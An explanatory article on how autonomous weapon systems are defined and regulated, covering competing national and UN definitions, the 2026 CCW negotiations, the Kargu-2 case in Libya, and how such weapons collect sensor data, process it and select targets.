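# Defining autonomy in weapon systems: how machines collect data, process it and select targets, and why commanders cannot always foresee the result

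## What an autonomous weapon is and who has to judge one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An ordinary artillery shell does not qualify, because its crew fires it at coordinates that a person chose, and even a shell that misses usually lands near them. By contrast, the crew of a Harpy, an Israeli munition built to destroy radars, launches it towards an area. It flies a search pattern there and dives into a radar when its sensor detects one that meets its stored criteria. The crew knows what sort of object the Harpy will strike, but not which one, where or when.

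Governments and scholars dispute the limits of this definition, but its core has wide support. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same wording in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A weapon doesn't have to be new or complicated, or use artificial intelligence, to meet the definition. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off, without anyone choosing the moment. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually in places without civilians, and almost always under the watch of an operator who can intervene. The ICRC fears that militaries are relaxing these practices as they bring AI into targeting and consider a wider range of targets.

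### The system and its functions

The munition is only one part of a weapon system. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also includes the launching platform, the sensor, the targeting process and any communications links the attack depends on. Software does some of the targeting, and operators usually do the rest. The parts may be in different places. For example, a radar on one vehicle can feed a computer on a second, which passes a firing order to a launcher on a third. This makes such a weapon harder to assess. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that several components, none of which can select and attack a target alone, may be able to do so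 once connected.

Scharre and Horowitz define autonomy, in its simplest sense, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car steers itself, but the passenger still picks the destination. An attack also involves many tasks: finding possible targets, tracking them, identifying them, ranking them, choosing which to strike, aiming, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. A machine may do some of these while people do the others.

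The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War is an early example of a weapon that steered itself. A submarine crew found an enemy ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller. Because the crew had already chosen the ship, only the steering was autonomous. For the same reason, the ICRC does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked.

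A searching munition's sensor may be no more advanced than a homing missile's, but the munition has more time and space to find a target, so its crew needs to know less before launch. The American HARM missile and the Harpy, for example, both home in on radar emissions. By the figures Scharre and Horowitz cite, a HARM has a range of 90 kilometres, flies at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Unless its crew fires it at a particular radar, it will probably run out of fuel and hit nothing. A Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours and has time to search.

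A weapon's complexity is separate from its autonomy. A mine is mechanically simple, yet nobody chooses its victim. A missile with elaborate image recognition may use it only to hit the tank a gunner selected.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials often describe the human role in terms of a loop in which a machine senses, acts and senses again. With a human in the loop, the machine performs its task and then waits for a person before it continues. For example, a fighter pilot attacking beyond visual range cannot see the enemy aircraft and relies on what a computer reports from radar and identification signals. But the missile does not launch until the pilot decides to fire.

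With a human on the loop, the machine operates by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have such modes because operators have no time to approve each shot during a large missile raid. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with such defensive systems in 2015. They also note that an engagement may be over before the operator can react, in which case the operator can only prevent further mistakes.

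When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated. One example in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) is CAPTOR, a mine that the United States fielded in 1979. It was anchored to the deep sea floor, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one.

The definition at the head of this section covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it, since both can select and attack targets without further human action. The same equipment can fall into different categories. UNIDIR notes that a Patriot battery can run manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically, so a judgement about "the Patriot" has to specify the mode. No general legal rule requires a human in or on the loop. According to CNAS, the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive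 on autonomy required commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and senior leaders to approve or reject novel uses of autonomy. It did not require a human in or on the loop throughout an attack, although some readers thought it did.

### Sensor matches and lawful targets

A weapon that selects targets compares its sensor readings with a stored description called a target profile. The profile may be a radar signal, a heat pattern, a shape, or a class of images that software learned from examples. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, an earlier statement of the organisation's position, describes it as "a generalized approximation of a type of target". A classifier is software that assigns an object to a category, usually with a numerical score. In the American autonomous weapons that CNAS describes, software compares each possible target with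 a library of approved ones, and the weapon does not fire if there is no match.

A false alarm occurs when a classifier labels something a target when it is not a lawful or intended one. Clutter is everything else the sensors pick up that can hide a target or resemble one. The deep sea has little clutter. The CAPTOR mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at the depths where it listened, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed away. Identifying targets is much harder on a road full of trucks. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it.

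International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, places three duties on those who attack. They must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and direct their attacks only at military targets. They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods with care, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties bind people, so a commander who lets a machine select targets still has all three.

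The ICRC's truck example shows that matching a target profile does not always satisfy the first duty. A profile describes how an object appears to a sensor, while the lawfulness of striking a truck depends on what people are using it for at that moment. The appearance of a warship or a tank normally indicates its use, but a truck's does not. A classifier that recognised the truck's model without error could still send the munition into a vehicle full of refugees.

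People also misidentify targets. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. This is a reason to compare an autonomous weapon with the people it would replace. It is weaker support for CNAS's hope that AI will reduce such errors, because a record of human mistakes doesn't show how often a machine would make them.

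### The people who judge

Suppose a navy wants a munition that searches a stretch of coast for enemy radars. At least six kinds of people will have to judge it, and they need different information about it.

The designer has to decide what goes into the target profile and what the munition should do when a reading is doubtful. UNIDIR stresses that a system can run with a large or tiny amount of permitted uncertainty, and that people set the threshold. The tester then asks how often the munition strikes the wrong thing, and in which conditions that figure holds. If the software keeps learning after the tests, the results can quickly go out of date, because the weapon in the field is no longer quite the one that was tested.

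Passing its tests may not be enough for a weapon to be fielded. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a munition that could fly out as far as 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that Defense Department leaders never fielded it, because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission.

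Before a state adopts a new weapon, a legal reviewer asks whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, must carry out this review, and the ICRC holds that they must repeat it if machine learning changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Reviewers still lack settled answers to some questions about machine learning. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), written after a US Cyber Command legal conference, lists ten open issues, starting with whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

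The commander, who decides to use the weapon in an attack and sets the terms, has a narrower problem and less time for it. The commander must decide, for example, whether a munition may search a particular stretch of coast for the next two hours. The ICRC argues that this decision must cover every strike the weapon could make in that area and period, because no further human decision is required after activation.

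The treaty drafter considers weapons in general, not one in particular, and has to say which ones states should ban or restrict, in words that will still fit when the technology has changed. This is hard because, as UNIDIR observes, autonomy is a characteristic that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so a list of technical features soon becomes outdated.

An investigator judges the weapon last, after a strike, and has to establish what it hit, why, and what the people involved could have known beforehand. Older automated systems have already produced cases to investigate. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. CNAS attributes the disaster to overload among the ship's human commanders, who were facing aircraft and gunboats at once beside a commercial air route.

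### Exact and statistical prediction

All these people need to know what the weapon will do, or what someone could have known about it in advance. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI, describes the everyday idea of predictability as the idea that AI should do what we expect it to do. This leaves open how detailed our expectations must be.

An exact prediction states what a weapon will do in a given case, such as that this munition will strike that radar at ten past two. A statistical prediction gives a rate or a range over many cases. Soldiers relied on statistical predictions long before autonomous weapons. They express a bomb's accuracy as its circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half of all bombs fall. CNAS gives that radius as 3,300 feet for American bombs over Germany in the Second World War. Bombardiers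 could not say where a single bomb would land, but planners knew that half would land more than 3,300 feet from the target, so they sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to target selection. Suppose tests have found that a classifier wrongly labels 2 in every 100 civilian trucks as military, and that 50 civilian trucks will pass under the sensor during one flight. The expected number of false alarms is 50 × 0.02, or one. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. About 98 flights in 100 will have three or fewer. A commander can know these probabilities without knowing which trucks the classifier will mislabel.

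The calculation depends on its assumptions. If the 50 trucks are all the same model and colour, the classifier may get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the calculated range no longer applies even though the average rate stays the same. If the tests took place in summer and the flight is in snow, the 2 per cent figure itself may be wrong.

Statistical predictability also differs from reliability, which UNIDIR describes as consistently good performance. If a type of munition fails on four of every ten launches, year after year, its overall failure rate is highly predictable, but the munition is unreliable.

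Whether a statistical prediction is good enough for a lawful attack is disputed. The ICRC accepts that forecasts about complex swarms would have to rest on probability distributions, and finds it difficult to believe that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such weapons. Reliance on probability cannot be the problem by itself, because that objection would also rule out every unguided bomb. The objection is stronger when nobody has measured the distribution in conditions like those of the attack.

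A bomb scatters around an aim point that a person chose, so a planner can draw a circle around that point on a map and check what lies inside. False alarms can occur wherever something in the search area resembles the target profile. To use a false-alarm rate, the commander therefore also needs to know how many such objects the area will contain while the weapon is searching it.

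## Deciding whether a weapon counts as autonomous

All official definitions of an autonomous weapon require a machine to act without a person at some stage of an attack, but they differ over which stage and how capable the machine must be. Navies have had autonomous weapons for decades under the broadest definition, while no known weapon meets the narrowest. A government that chooses a definition therefore also chooses which of its weapons will face special rules.

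### The American, Red Cross, British and Chinese tests

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote the current version in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including one that an operator supervises and can override. In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it. The test is whether a person has to act again between activation and attack. The 2012 version had "a human operator", but removing "human" changed little because the directive defines an operator as a person, as the international law professor Sari (2026) points out.

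The American test does not depend on how technically sophisticated a weapon is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* makes this point, though it also equates the definition with a human "out of the loop", which is narrower than the directive's wording.

American policy has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons. A U.S. Senate bill describes these as weapons meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets by itself.

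The ICRC's test is based on what it calls the critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same terms. The American and ICRC tests classify most weapons the same way but differ in how they treat mines. The ICRC includes them. The wording of the American definition also covers mines, but the directive exempts them from its rules.

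Britain used to define autonomy much more strictly. A 2017 Ministry of Defence doctrine paper reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that test, a machine told to cut off a town's supplies would have to understand the purpose of the order and work out for itself that it should destroy a bridge. No weapon in service is known to do this. The paper also stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The strict definition made that claim easy to make, and Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose it for that reason. A 2022 doctrine paper on air power replaced the 2017 text and loosened the test, though it remains stricter than the American one. The new paper repeats the 2017 statement only for armed autonomous aircraft.

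China's criteria are narrower still. Its position paper for UN talks in April 2018 listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it carries a lethal payload, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five, few armed forces would want one, since they could neither recall it nor predict how it would change. In 2022 China used similar characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and allowed for an acceptable kind that stays under human control. This position is easier to defend because the list now describes what states should ban, and other weapons can still count as autonomous.

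### The United Nations wording

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, but the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed on one six months later.

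The experts in the GGE on LAWS had argued for years over single words. In September 2025, their draft described a weapon that can "select and engage" a target without a human user intervening, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group's working draft of 18 December, the *Rolling Text* (2025), used the words "identify, select, and engage".

The extra verb, "identify", matters because people always do some of the identifying. Even with a Harpy, they compile the library of radar signals that the munition searches for. If the machine must identify targets as well as select them, a state could point to that human contribution and claim that its weapon falls outside the definition. Sari raised this problem shortly before the final session, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), and urged the experts to drop "identify" and treat identification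 as part of selection. They kept the word, but the December draft already provided that a weapon is not excluded merely because a person set the parameters of its targets. The final text keeps a similar provision, which solves most of the problem.

The wording is now agreed. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Press reports put the agreement in the early hours of the next day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report separately from the drafts of July and 3 September. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human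 operator intervening.

Before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of this paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose.

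He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". Suppose officers have found an armoured column at a river crossing and send munitions to destroy it. Because the officers determined the group themselves, munitions that can attack only the vehicles in that column fall outside the definition. Munitions sent to destroy any tank in the valley fall within it, because the officers have named only a class of target and the munitions select which tanks to strike.

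The chair's reading is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, but it has less authority than the text they adopted. In the same session, Türkiye said for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and open to later revision. The whole text is also non-binding, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

In August the ICRC (2026) had called the paragraph in the July draft workable and warned states not to narrow it. After the final night, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had substantially weakened the text in the last hours. The phrase about loss of life might narrow the definition, since a state could argue that a weapon built to destroy radars kills people only incidentally. The chair's reading mostly rules out that argument, because a missile that can destroy a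 radar can usually kill its crew. Lundgren and Wood instead find the phrase too broad, because even a system that shoots only at missiles can kill someone when debris falls on a town.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the experts cut from other parts of their report as Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes. The experts' report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The agreed definition therefore does not include predictability, and the rest of the report does not expressly require it, although the chair said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

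### Five weapons under five tests

Five weapons show how much the tests differ. Two are the landmine and the Harpy. The third is a heat-seeking missile. A pilot chooses an aircraft, and the missile locks on to it before the pilot fires. The fourth is Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles at close range. In its automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at them by itself. The fifth is a small attack drone with machine-vision terminal guidance. Its operator marks a vehicle on a video screen, and software keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

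The verdicts below follow from the wording of each test. Government lawyers could contest several of them.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UK, 2017 | China, 2018 | UN experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes by its wording, but exempt | Yes | No | No | Disputable |
| Heat-seeking missile | No | No | No | No | No |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
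| Machine-vision drone | No, unless its software can pick the target | No, unless its software can pick the target | No | No | No, unless its software can pick the target |

Every entry in the British and Chinese columns is "no", so under either test a state could own all five weapons and truthfully deny having autonomous ones. The mine comes closest to meeting China's list. It is lethal, it needs no control once someone has laid it, most types cannot be called off, and it detonates regardless of who steps on it. But it does not learn, which the list also requires.

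The mine is also the hardest case for the UN wording. A pressure fuse reacts to weight, which may or may not count as identifying and selecting a target, depending on how the wording is interpreted. The answer matters little in practice because the CCW already has a protocol on mines. Phalanx's usual targets have nobody aboard, but its gun could also destroy a manned aircraft, and under the chair's reading that capability is enough for the weapon to count as lethal.

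All five tests exclude the heat-seeking missile, but only because the pilot chose the aircraft. Some missiles can lock on after launch. The pilot still chooses the target when firing one at an aircraft seen on radar with no other aircraft nearby. But if the pilot fires it into a patch of sky in case something is there, the missile selects the target, and it counts as autonomous under the American, ICRC and UN tests.

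The drone's classification is the most likely to change without anyone noticing. A drone that waits for its operator to mark a vehicle can have the same airframe, camera and warhead as one that searches for vehicles by itself, and a software update can turn one into the other.

### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Many writers try to decide which weapons are autonomous by classing machines as automatic, automated or autonomous. In the usual version, which Scharre and Horowitz describe, an automatic device gives a simple, fixed response, as a tripwire does. An automated system follows more elaborate rules. An autonomous system directs itself, or learns, in ways that people cannot easily predict from its code. These categories reflect real differences between a tripwire and a learning machine, but the boundaries between them are unclear.

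When engineers improve a weapon one step at a time, it is hard to tell when it becomes autonomous. They might start with a mine that has a pressure fuse, then add a magnetic sensor so that only vehicles set it off, then a microphone that compares engine noise with stored recordings, then a rule that lets the first two vehicles of a convoy pass. Each change makes the mine more selective, but none obviously makes it automated or autonomous. In a 2019 report quoted by Lundgren and Wood, the ICRC found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems".

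The scheme also makes the answer depend on who is judging. A weapon's behaviour may surprise the soldier who launches it but not the engineer who wrote its software, so the soldier would class it as autonomous and the engineer as automated. The scheme also does not address most critics' main worry that nobody chooses the particular victim, which is true even of a simple mine.

Lundgren and Wood prefer a sliding scale, with mechanical devices at one end and full moral agents at the other. They hold that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law, so in one sense every machine is automatic. If they are right, a government can set the threshold for "autonomous" anywhere on the scale and call everything below it automated. A rule that relied only on the words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" would give it a strong reason to do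 so.

### One definition or several

Lundgren and Wood sort existing definitions into two groups. Under the "standard" view, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input. They find this view in the work of the US Defense Department, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars. The "demanding" view adds requirements about the machine's abilities. Their examples are Britain's 2017 doctrine and a 2022 definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard.

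The standard definition of an autonomous weapon faces three objections. Read literally, it covers living things, including attack dogs, the bats that the United States tried to turn into firebombs in the Second World War, and even soldiers. It also describes a weapon by what it "can" do, so a weapon that has broken down might fall outside the rules until someone repairs it. Finally, it is too broad, because it groups missile interceptors, mines and armed drones together, perhaps along with chatbots that choose people online and send them propaganda. A few extra words would fix the first two problems. The third is more serious, although the chatbots count only if a message can be a weapon, which few negotiators in Geneva would accept.

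Lundgren and Wood object to the demanding view mainly because it prejudges the debate. If a definition requires an autonomous weapon to learn in the field, they argue, nobody could adequately test the weapon, because it may rewrite its own program after the tests. A state therefore could not complete the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires. The weapon might also break the protocol's ban on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit. Every autonomous weapon would then be unlawful by definition, and supporters of a ban would win without arguing for it. Britain's 2017 test prejudged the debate in the other direction by leaving nothing to regulate. Lundgren and Wood therefore want a basic definition that leaves open whether the weapons are acceptable, whether they already exist, and what their users employ them for.

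This demand is sound, but their case against Taddeo and Blanchard is weaker than they suggest. The 2022 definition requires a machine that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. It adds that the machine "may also" be able to change the rules by which it does so, which makes learning optional. The requirement to change internal states is easy to meet, since any computer that stores a sensor reading does it. In one respect the definition is even wider than the standard view, because it covers a machine that can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention. Because of the "or", it might include a heat-seeking missile.

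Lundgren and Wood propose a base to which users add parts, instead of a single definition. The base covers machine-based weapons that, when they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation with no human input at the time. The words "machine-based" exclude dogs and soldiers, and "when they work properly" means that a broken weapon is still covered. Users then fill in slots, the most important of which are the level of autonomy, written "level n", and the functions in which the machine has it. Lundgren and Wood suggest using the American targeting sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess to list these functions. Other slots record whether designers meant the weapon to kill, whether it attacks people or objects, whether it moves or works in a swarm, and whether it attacks by jamming or through computer networks.

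The schema would describe the Harpy as a weapon against objects that finds, tracks, targets and engages radars by itself, and is lethal to anyone near its target. This is far more informative than the word "autonomous" alone, because it shows that the Harpy and a drone that hunts individual soldiers raise different problems, though they belong to the same broad class.

"Level n" needs a scale, but Lundgren and Wood point to several existing ones without choosing between them. Their template for functions replaces "identify, select and engage" with whatever functions the user names, so it can widen the class of autonomous weapons, although they present it as a refinement. If someone names only tracking, for example, a heat-seeking missile counts as an autonomous weapon with autonomy in tracking, even though it does not meet the base definition.

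One objection is that a treaty needs a single definition. An officer has to know whether a rule applies to a given weapon, and a state that could assemble its own definition would exclude its own weapons. Lundgren and Wood partly answer this objection, because they intend the base definition to support general rules and the refinements to support specific ones. A treaty could work this way. The ICRC wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which requires a broad definition for the treaty's scope and narrower ones for the bans.

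Even so, each of those narrower definitions draws another line, and some weapons will fall just on either side of it. The schema lists places where drafters could draw that line and leaves the choice to them. It also relies on the parties being open about the political aims behind the definitions they prefer. Scholars may be open about this, but states protecting a weapons programme have good reason not to be, and under the CCW's consensus rule any one of them can block a text. The schema is therefore more useful for preparing a treaty than for reaching agreement on one.

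### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Even an agreed definition is hard to apply when the facts are missing. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish attack drone that its maker, STM, has marketed as having both manual and autonomous modes. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on its use in Libya in 2020 against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Many commentators took the report as describing the first recorded attack on people by an autonomous weapon.

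The panel's wording is less definite. As the website AI Consciousness Tracker quotes the report, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and "remotely engaged" the fighters. The "or" makes it unclear which kind of weapon made which attack, and "remotely" could suggest an operator at a distance. The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with the operator. This means the weapons could finish an attack without a radio link, but an operator could still have chosen the target, because a drone needs no link to attack a vehicle its operator has already marked.

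These words could describe at least three kinds of attack. An operator may have flown the drone all the way to its target, or marked a target and let the software fly the last stretch. Or someone may have launched the drone into an area where its software picked out a target. The machine selected the target only in the third case, but a witness on the ground would have seen much the same thing in all three.

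Tests based on capability avoid part of this problem. If the Kargu-2 can select and attack targets by itself, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition even when someone steers it by hand. To determine whether a particular attack was autonomous, an investigator still has to know which mode the drone was in. The evidence for that is in the drone's settings, its logs and its crew's memory, which outsiders seldom have access to. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) likewise reports that public information about current wars does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

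### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, to consider the experts' text and decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. The talks ran through the last night and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Delegates had by then spent hours arguing over a few words, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report.

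States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to an Associated Press report on WFTV. They did not commit to making it binding. A News reports that, under the new two-year mandate, a group of governmental experts will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

Many states had wanted more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that negotiations start at once. Austria had told the preparatory meeting in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) counts Ukraine among those that supported or would accept a protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres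 had set the end of 2026 as his deadline.

Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states had backed a move to negotiations by September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. In October, by the ICRC's count, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument. Neither majority was enough for a decision at the conference, because any member could block one by objecting.

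Russia did most to hold up the talks. Diplomats told InfoCom that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. In September its delegation had said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how people control them. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Before the experts adopted their text, Türkiye had said that their work should not lead to a binding instrument.

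Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, since states now have a mandate and a deadline for writing an instrument after more than a decade of discussion, but the countries that resisted binding rules can do so again in 2028.

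InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Those talks would not need Russian or American consent, and the participants could choose a broader definition than the one the experts adopted in September. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and several main producers of these weapons would probably stay out.

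## Following a weapon through collecting, processing and selecting

Between activation and attack, an autonomous weapon collects readings from its sensors, processes them into an estimate of what is around it, and selects one of the options its makers and users left open. It usually repeats these three steps many times, because the readings change as the weapon and its surroundings move. Suppose an army sends a munition to search a valley road for truck-mounted rocket launchers. The munition's camera records the road, and its software finds vehicle-sized objects in the images and scores how closely each resembles a launcher. A rule then determines which of them, if any, the munition attacks.

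Separating the steps helps an investigator locate a mistake. If the munition hits a fuel tanker instead of a launcher, fog may have blurred the image, the software may have scored the tanker as a likely launcher, or the selection rule may have accepted a poor match. The remedies would be, respectively, a different sensor, a better classifier and a stricter rule.

### Related models

The wording "collect, process, select" has no known originator, but similar models exist. Roboticists have long described machines as sensing, thinking and acting. The SIPRI study *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) uses the terms sense, decide and act. Its "sense" includes the software that interprets the readings, so it covers collecting and most of processing. "Decide" corresponds to selecting, and "act" covers the motors, fins and warhead that carry out the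 result. The "collect, process, select" model leaves out acting because a missile can select the right launcher and still miss it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof described nearly the same steps in her 2015 article *The Killer Robots Are Here*. She defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself, based on conclusions drawn from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints. By including constraints, she made explicit that people limit the weapon's options beforehand.

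Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, gives a more mechanical account in its policy note *Targeting People* (2019). Sensors acquire data, algorithms classify it against stored target profiles, and actuators apply force, without a person evaluating the data first. NATO's similar list of critical functions, cited in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), consists of sense, identify and engage. Neither account has a separate step for selecting. Both are adequate for a weapon that attacks whatever matches its profile, but they do not explain what happens when two objects match and the weapon can attack only one.

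### Collecting

Sensors measure physical quantities such as light, heat and radio waves. Software has to infer from these measurements whether a launcher is present. Each kind of sensor misses some important information.

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 20 microseconds has travelled six kilometres, so the object is three kilometres away. A change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. A truck driving across the beam is hard to pick out because its echo has nearly the same frequency as the echo from the ground behind it. Radar works at night and through most cloud, but hills block it. A small radar records little detail. With an antenna 30 centimetres wide and a wavelength of three centimetres, the beam is roughly 300 metres across at a distance of three kilometres, so two trucks side by side can produce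 a single echo.

An infrared sensor measures the heat that objects radiate. A running engine stands out on a cold night, but a truck that has stood idle for hours may not. Around dawn and dusk, many objects are briefly the same temperature as the ground, which makes them hard to detect. Thick fog and heavy rain weaken the signal. A single infrared image shows an object's direction but not its distance.

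An ordinary camera records shape and colour in more detail if there is enough light and nothing is in the way, but the detail falls quickly with distance. If a camera has 1,000 pixels across a 50-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 93 centimetres at one kilometre, so a seven-metre truck is only seven or eight pixels long. At 200 metres, the truck is about 37 pixels long. The software may therefore have too little detail to tell a launcher from a truck until the munition is close and has little time left to turn away.

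The Harpy carries a radio receiver, which transmits nothing. Such a receiver measures the frequency, length, spacing and direction of radar pulses. It can recognise a type of radar from far away but cannot detect one that is switched off. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that a Harpy automatically aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

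### Processing

Processing starts with the software removing what noise it can, then looking for readings strong enough to suggest an object. Suppose a radar divides the valley into 10,000 cells, and noise alone pushes a cell over the detection threshold once in 10,000 readings. Each scan then produces one false detection on average. If the software waits until the same cell exceeds the threshold on two scans in a row, and the noise is independent from scan to scan, noise causes a false detection only about once in 10,000 scans. But the second scan takes time, and it doesn't rule out a boulder, which returns an echo every time.

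A tracker then links detections over time. It predicts an object's next position from its earlier ones, and corrects the prediction when a new reading arrives. If it predicts a truck at 2,940 metres and the radar measures 2,960, a tracker that gives the new reading a weight of 40 per cent estimates 2,948. A higher weight would help the tracker follow sudden changes of speed, but would also make its estimates noisier. If the truck disappears under a bridge, the tracker can go on predicting its position for a while. When a truck comes out on the other side, the software has to determine whether it is the same one.

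Fusion combines readings from several sensors. The American air-defence network SAGE did this from the late 1950s. As CNAS describes it, the network took in data from radars around the edge of the continental United States, generated tracks of reported targets and showed operators which air defences were in range. The machine did the collecting and processing, and the operators then selected targets and ordered an attack. Later, SAGE could send updates to the weapons without a person relaying them.

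Fusion can make an estimate much more certain, sometimes without good reason. Suppose one in ten large vehicles on the valley road is a launcher, so the odds that a given vehicle is one are 1 to 9. A launcher is six times as likely as another vehicle to produce the radar echo detected, and three times as likely to produce the heat pattern. If the two clues are independent, the software can multiply the odds by both figures, giving 18 to 9, or a probability of 67 per cent. But both sensors may be responding to the same thing, such as the vehicle's size. In the extreme case, the heat pattern adds nothing to the radar echo, and the odds are 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 per cent. The software must also be right that the echo and the heat came from the same vehicle.

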